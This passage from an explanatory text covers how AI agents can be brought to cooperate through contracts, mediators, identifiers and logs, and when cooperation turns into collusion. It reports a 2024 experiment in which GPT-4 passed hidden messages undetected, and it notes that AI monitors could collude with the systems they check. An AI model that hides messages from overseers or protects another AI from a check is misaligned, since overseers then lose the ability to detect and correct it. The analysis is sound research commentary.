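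A contract changes the agents' payoffs but leaves them free to choose their actions. Suppose A and B agree that anyone who defects pays the other 1.5 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2.5 instead of 4, and each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

Somebody has to observe the agents' actions to enforce this contract. If there are only noisy signals, the payment has to be larger, like the 2.5 points that agents with separate public signals paid after every bad signal. Those agents paid only to keep their cooperation going. A binding contract makes the same payment compulsory, so it works even for agents that are impatient or meet only once, but it still requires monitoring.

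Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in four social dilemmas. Without any mechanism to support cooperation, the models defected throughout. Contracts and mediators produced cooperation most effectively, while repeated play was far less effective when the models' partners varied. Because the contracts depended on the agents' true actions, the experiment shows how well enforcement works when agents cannot hide defection.

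The devices themselves can be corrupt or mistaken. Sun and colleagues draw examples from blockchains, shared ledgers maintained by many computers, where whoever decides the order of transactions can see other people's trades in advance and insert a profitable one ahead of them. Similarly, a mediator that checks agents' private parameters could take a bribe to misreport them, and no single agent could prove it. A smart contract, a program that runs automatically on a blockchain, reduces the need to trust one mediator but still depends on the data people give it.

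| Device | What someone has to verify | How an agent can still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Readable program | The program shown is the one that acts | Use a second program elsewhere |
| Mediator | Who has delegated, and whether the mediator follows its plan | Bribe the mediator or act outside the arrangement |
| Contract | The actions or signals that determine payments | Hide the action or distort the signal |
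| Smart contract | The data that determine the outcome | Supply false data |

Sun and colleagues also found that most devices in use in 2023 did not make cheating impossible. Operators watched for cheating and penalised it afterwards, so the problem of detection remained. This approach is weakest when a single defection can be very profitable. In one incident, somebody exploited this weakness and caused a loss of $20 million.

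Binding threats can also make mistaken punishment more dangerous, because an agent that has to retaliate cannot stop when it learns that the other agent did not defect. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. They recommend keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions and designing commitments that agents can renegotiate. However, a threat that a human can cancel may be less credible. Commitments can also support extortion, since a victim is more likely to pay a hacker who is bound to restore the stolen data.

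### Identifiers, logs and attribution

Enforcement requires knowing which agent did what. In *New Memo* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation summarises proposals from a workshop it held with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The proposals include standard agent identifiers, model registries, continuous monitoring and an incident reporting system. The memo also recommends testing how agents behave with one another, and creating incentives such as liability rules and insurance.

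Lasting identifiers would make it harder for defectors to return under new names, and shared logs would help agents agree on when to punish. Neither would reveal an agent's strategy, but identifiers would let partners pool their evidence. A thousand partners who each dealt with the same agent once would together have a record of a thousand rounds, but it would be useful only if the agent treated them all alike and did not change in the meantime.

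It is unclear what should count as the same agent. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer that releases "Model A.1", with slightly different weights, after "Model A" is penalised. If the new version gets a clean record, the penalty has little effect. If it inherits the old record, it may be penalised for behaviour that the developer has corrected. Making the owner liable would avoid some of this difficulty, because a company cannot replace itself as easily as it can replace a model.

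Logs may also show that something went wrong but not who caused it. If three agents keep adjusting to one another and prices rise, each may have responded reasonably to the other two. Idowu and colleagues add that investigators may be unable to trace the result to a particular component or training decision. More detailed logs would help but would expose private data. Hammond and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that can verify an agent's behaviour without revealing everything about it.

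### When cooperation is collusion

Two farmers who limit how much water they draw from a shared well and two shops that keep their prices high can face the same prisoner's dilemma. The payoff table has no entry for the shops' customers, who lose when the shops cooperate. The same methods of detecting and punishing defection can therefore support both arrangements.

According to Idowu and colleagues, collusion is easiest when a few agents meet repeatedly, can observe one another and can punish cheating. Many remedies for collusion therefore make defection harder to see. In an open auction, members of a cartel can spot a rival bid and retaliate at once, but with sealed bids a member can undercut the others and win before they notice. Platforms for AI agents could similarly delay or combine the information agents receive, hide agents' identities, or keep changing their partners.

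Another remedy protects defectors from punishment. In a scheme by Banerjee that Idowu and colleagues describe, a regulator promises to compensate the first seller to cut its price for revenue it loses if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. A seller then has little to fear from defecting. In theory, the promise alone restores competition, so the regulator never has to pay. The same promise would also destroy a useful agreement, such as one to preserve a fishery.

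These remedies conflict with the proposal for agent identifiers, which make agents easier to recognise. One compromise is to show the records to an outside overseer but not to the competing agents. This may suit a market, but the two farmers need to know for themselves how much water is left. Agents may also communicate in ways the overseer misses. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages undetected 26% of the time, and newer models may be better at this.

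The problem also affects AI safety, because several safety methods rely on one AI system to check another. If the two learned to trust and protect each other, the checks would fail.

Researchers disagree about how to define collusion. Hammond and colleagues write that the term usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) likewise emphasises a group that advances its own interests at the expense of other participants. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) bases its definition on whether agents communicated, explicitly or implicitly, and whether their actions harmed other agents or outsiders, as judged by whoever runs the platform. The colluding agents need not be better off by their own standards. This avoids having to work out what an AI agent wants, but it gives the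 platform's operator great power over what counts as harm, and an operator that profits from high prices might see no harm in them.

An overseer can compare agents' behaviour with a competitive baseline, meaning what they would do if they acted independently. Idowu and colleagues caution that agents trained on similar data may behave alike without coordinating, and that in new kinds of markets nobody knows what competition should look like. The farmers also depart from the baseline when they save water, so an overseer who finds a departure still has to work out who gains and who loses to know whether it does harm.

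Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless expect large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate to do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while improvements in the ability to coerce others tend to cancel out. They add that historically, larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller, parasitic ones. But the argument about cooperation applies only to the participants, and the one about coercion assumes that everyone improves at a similar rate. If sellers have agents that can monitor and bind one another while their customers do not, neither argument gives much reason to expect that the customers will be protected. Dafoe and colleagues present their view as a hypothesis and leave open when the harm to outsiders would outweigh the benefits.
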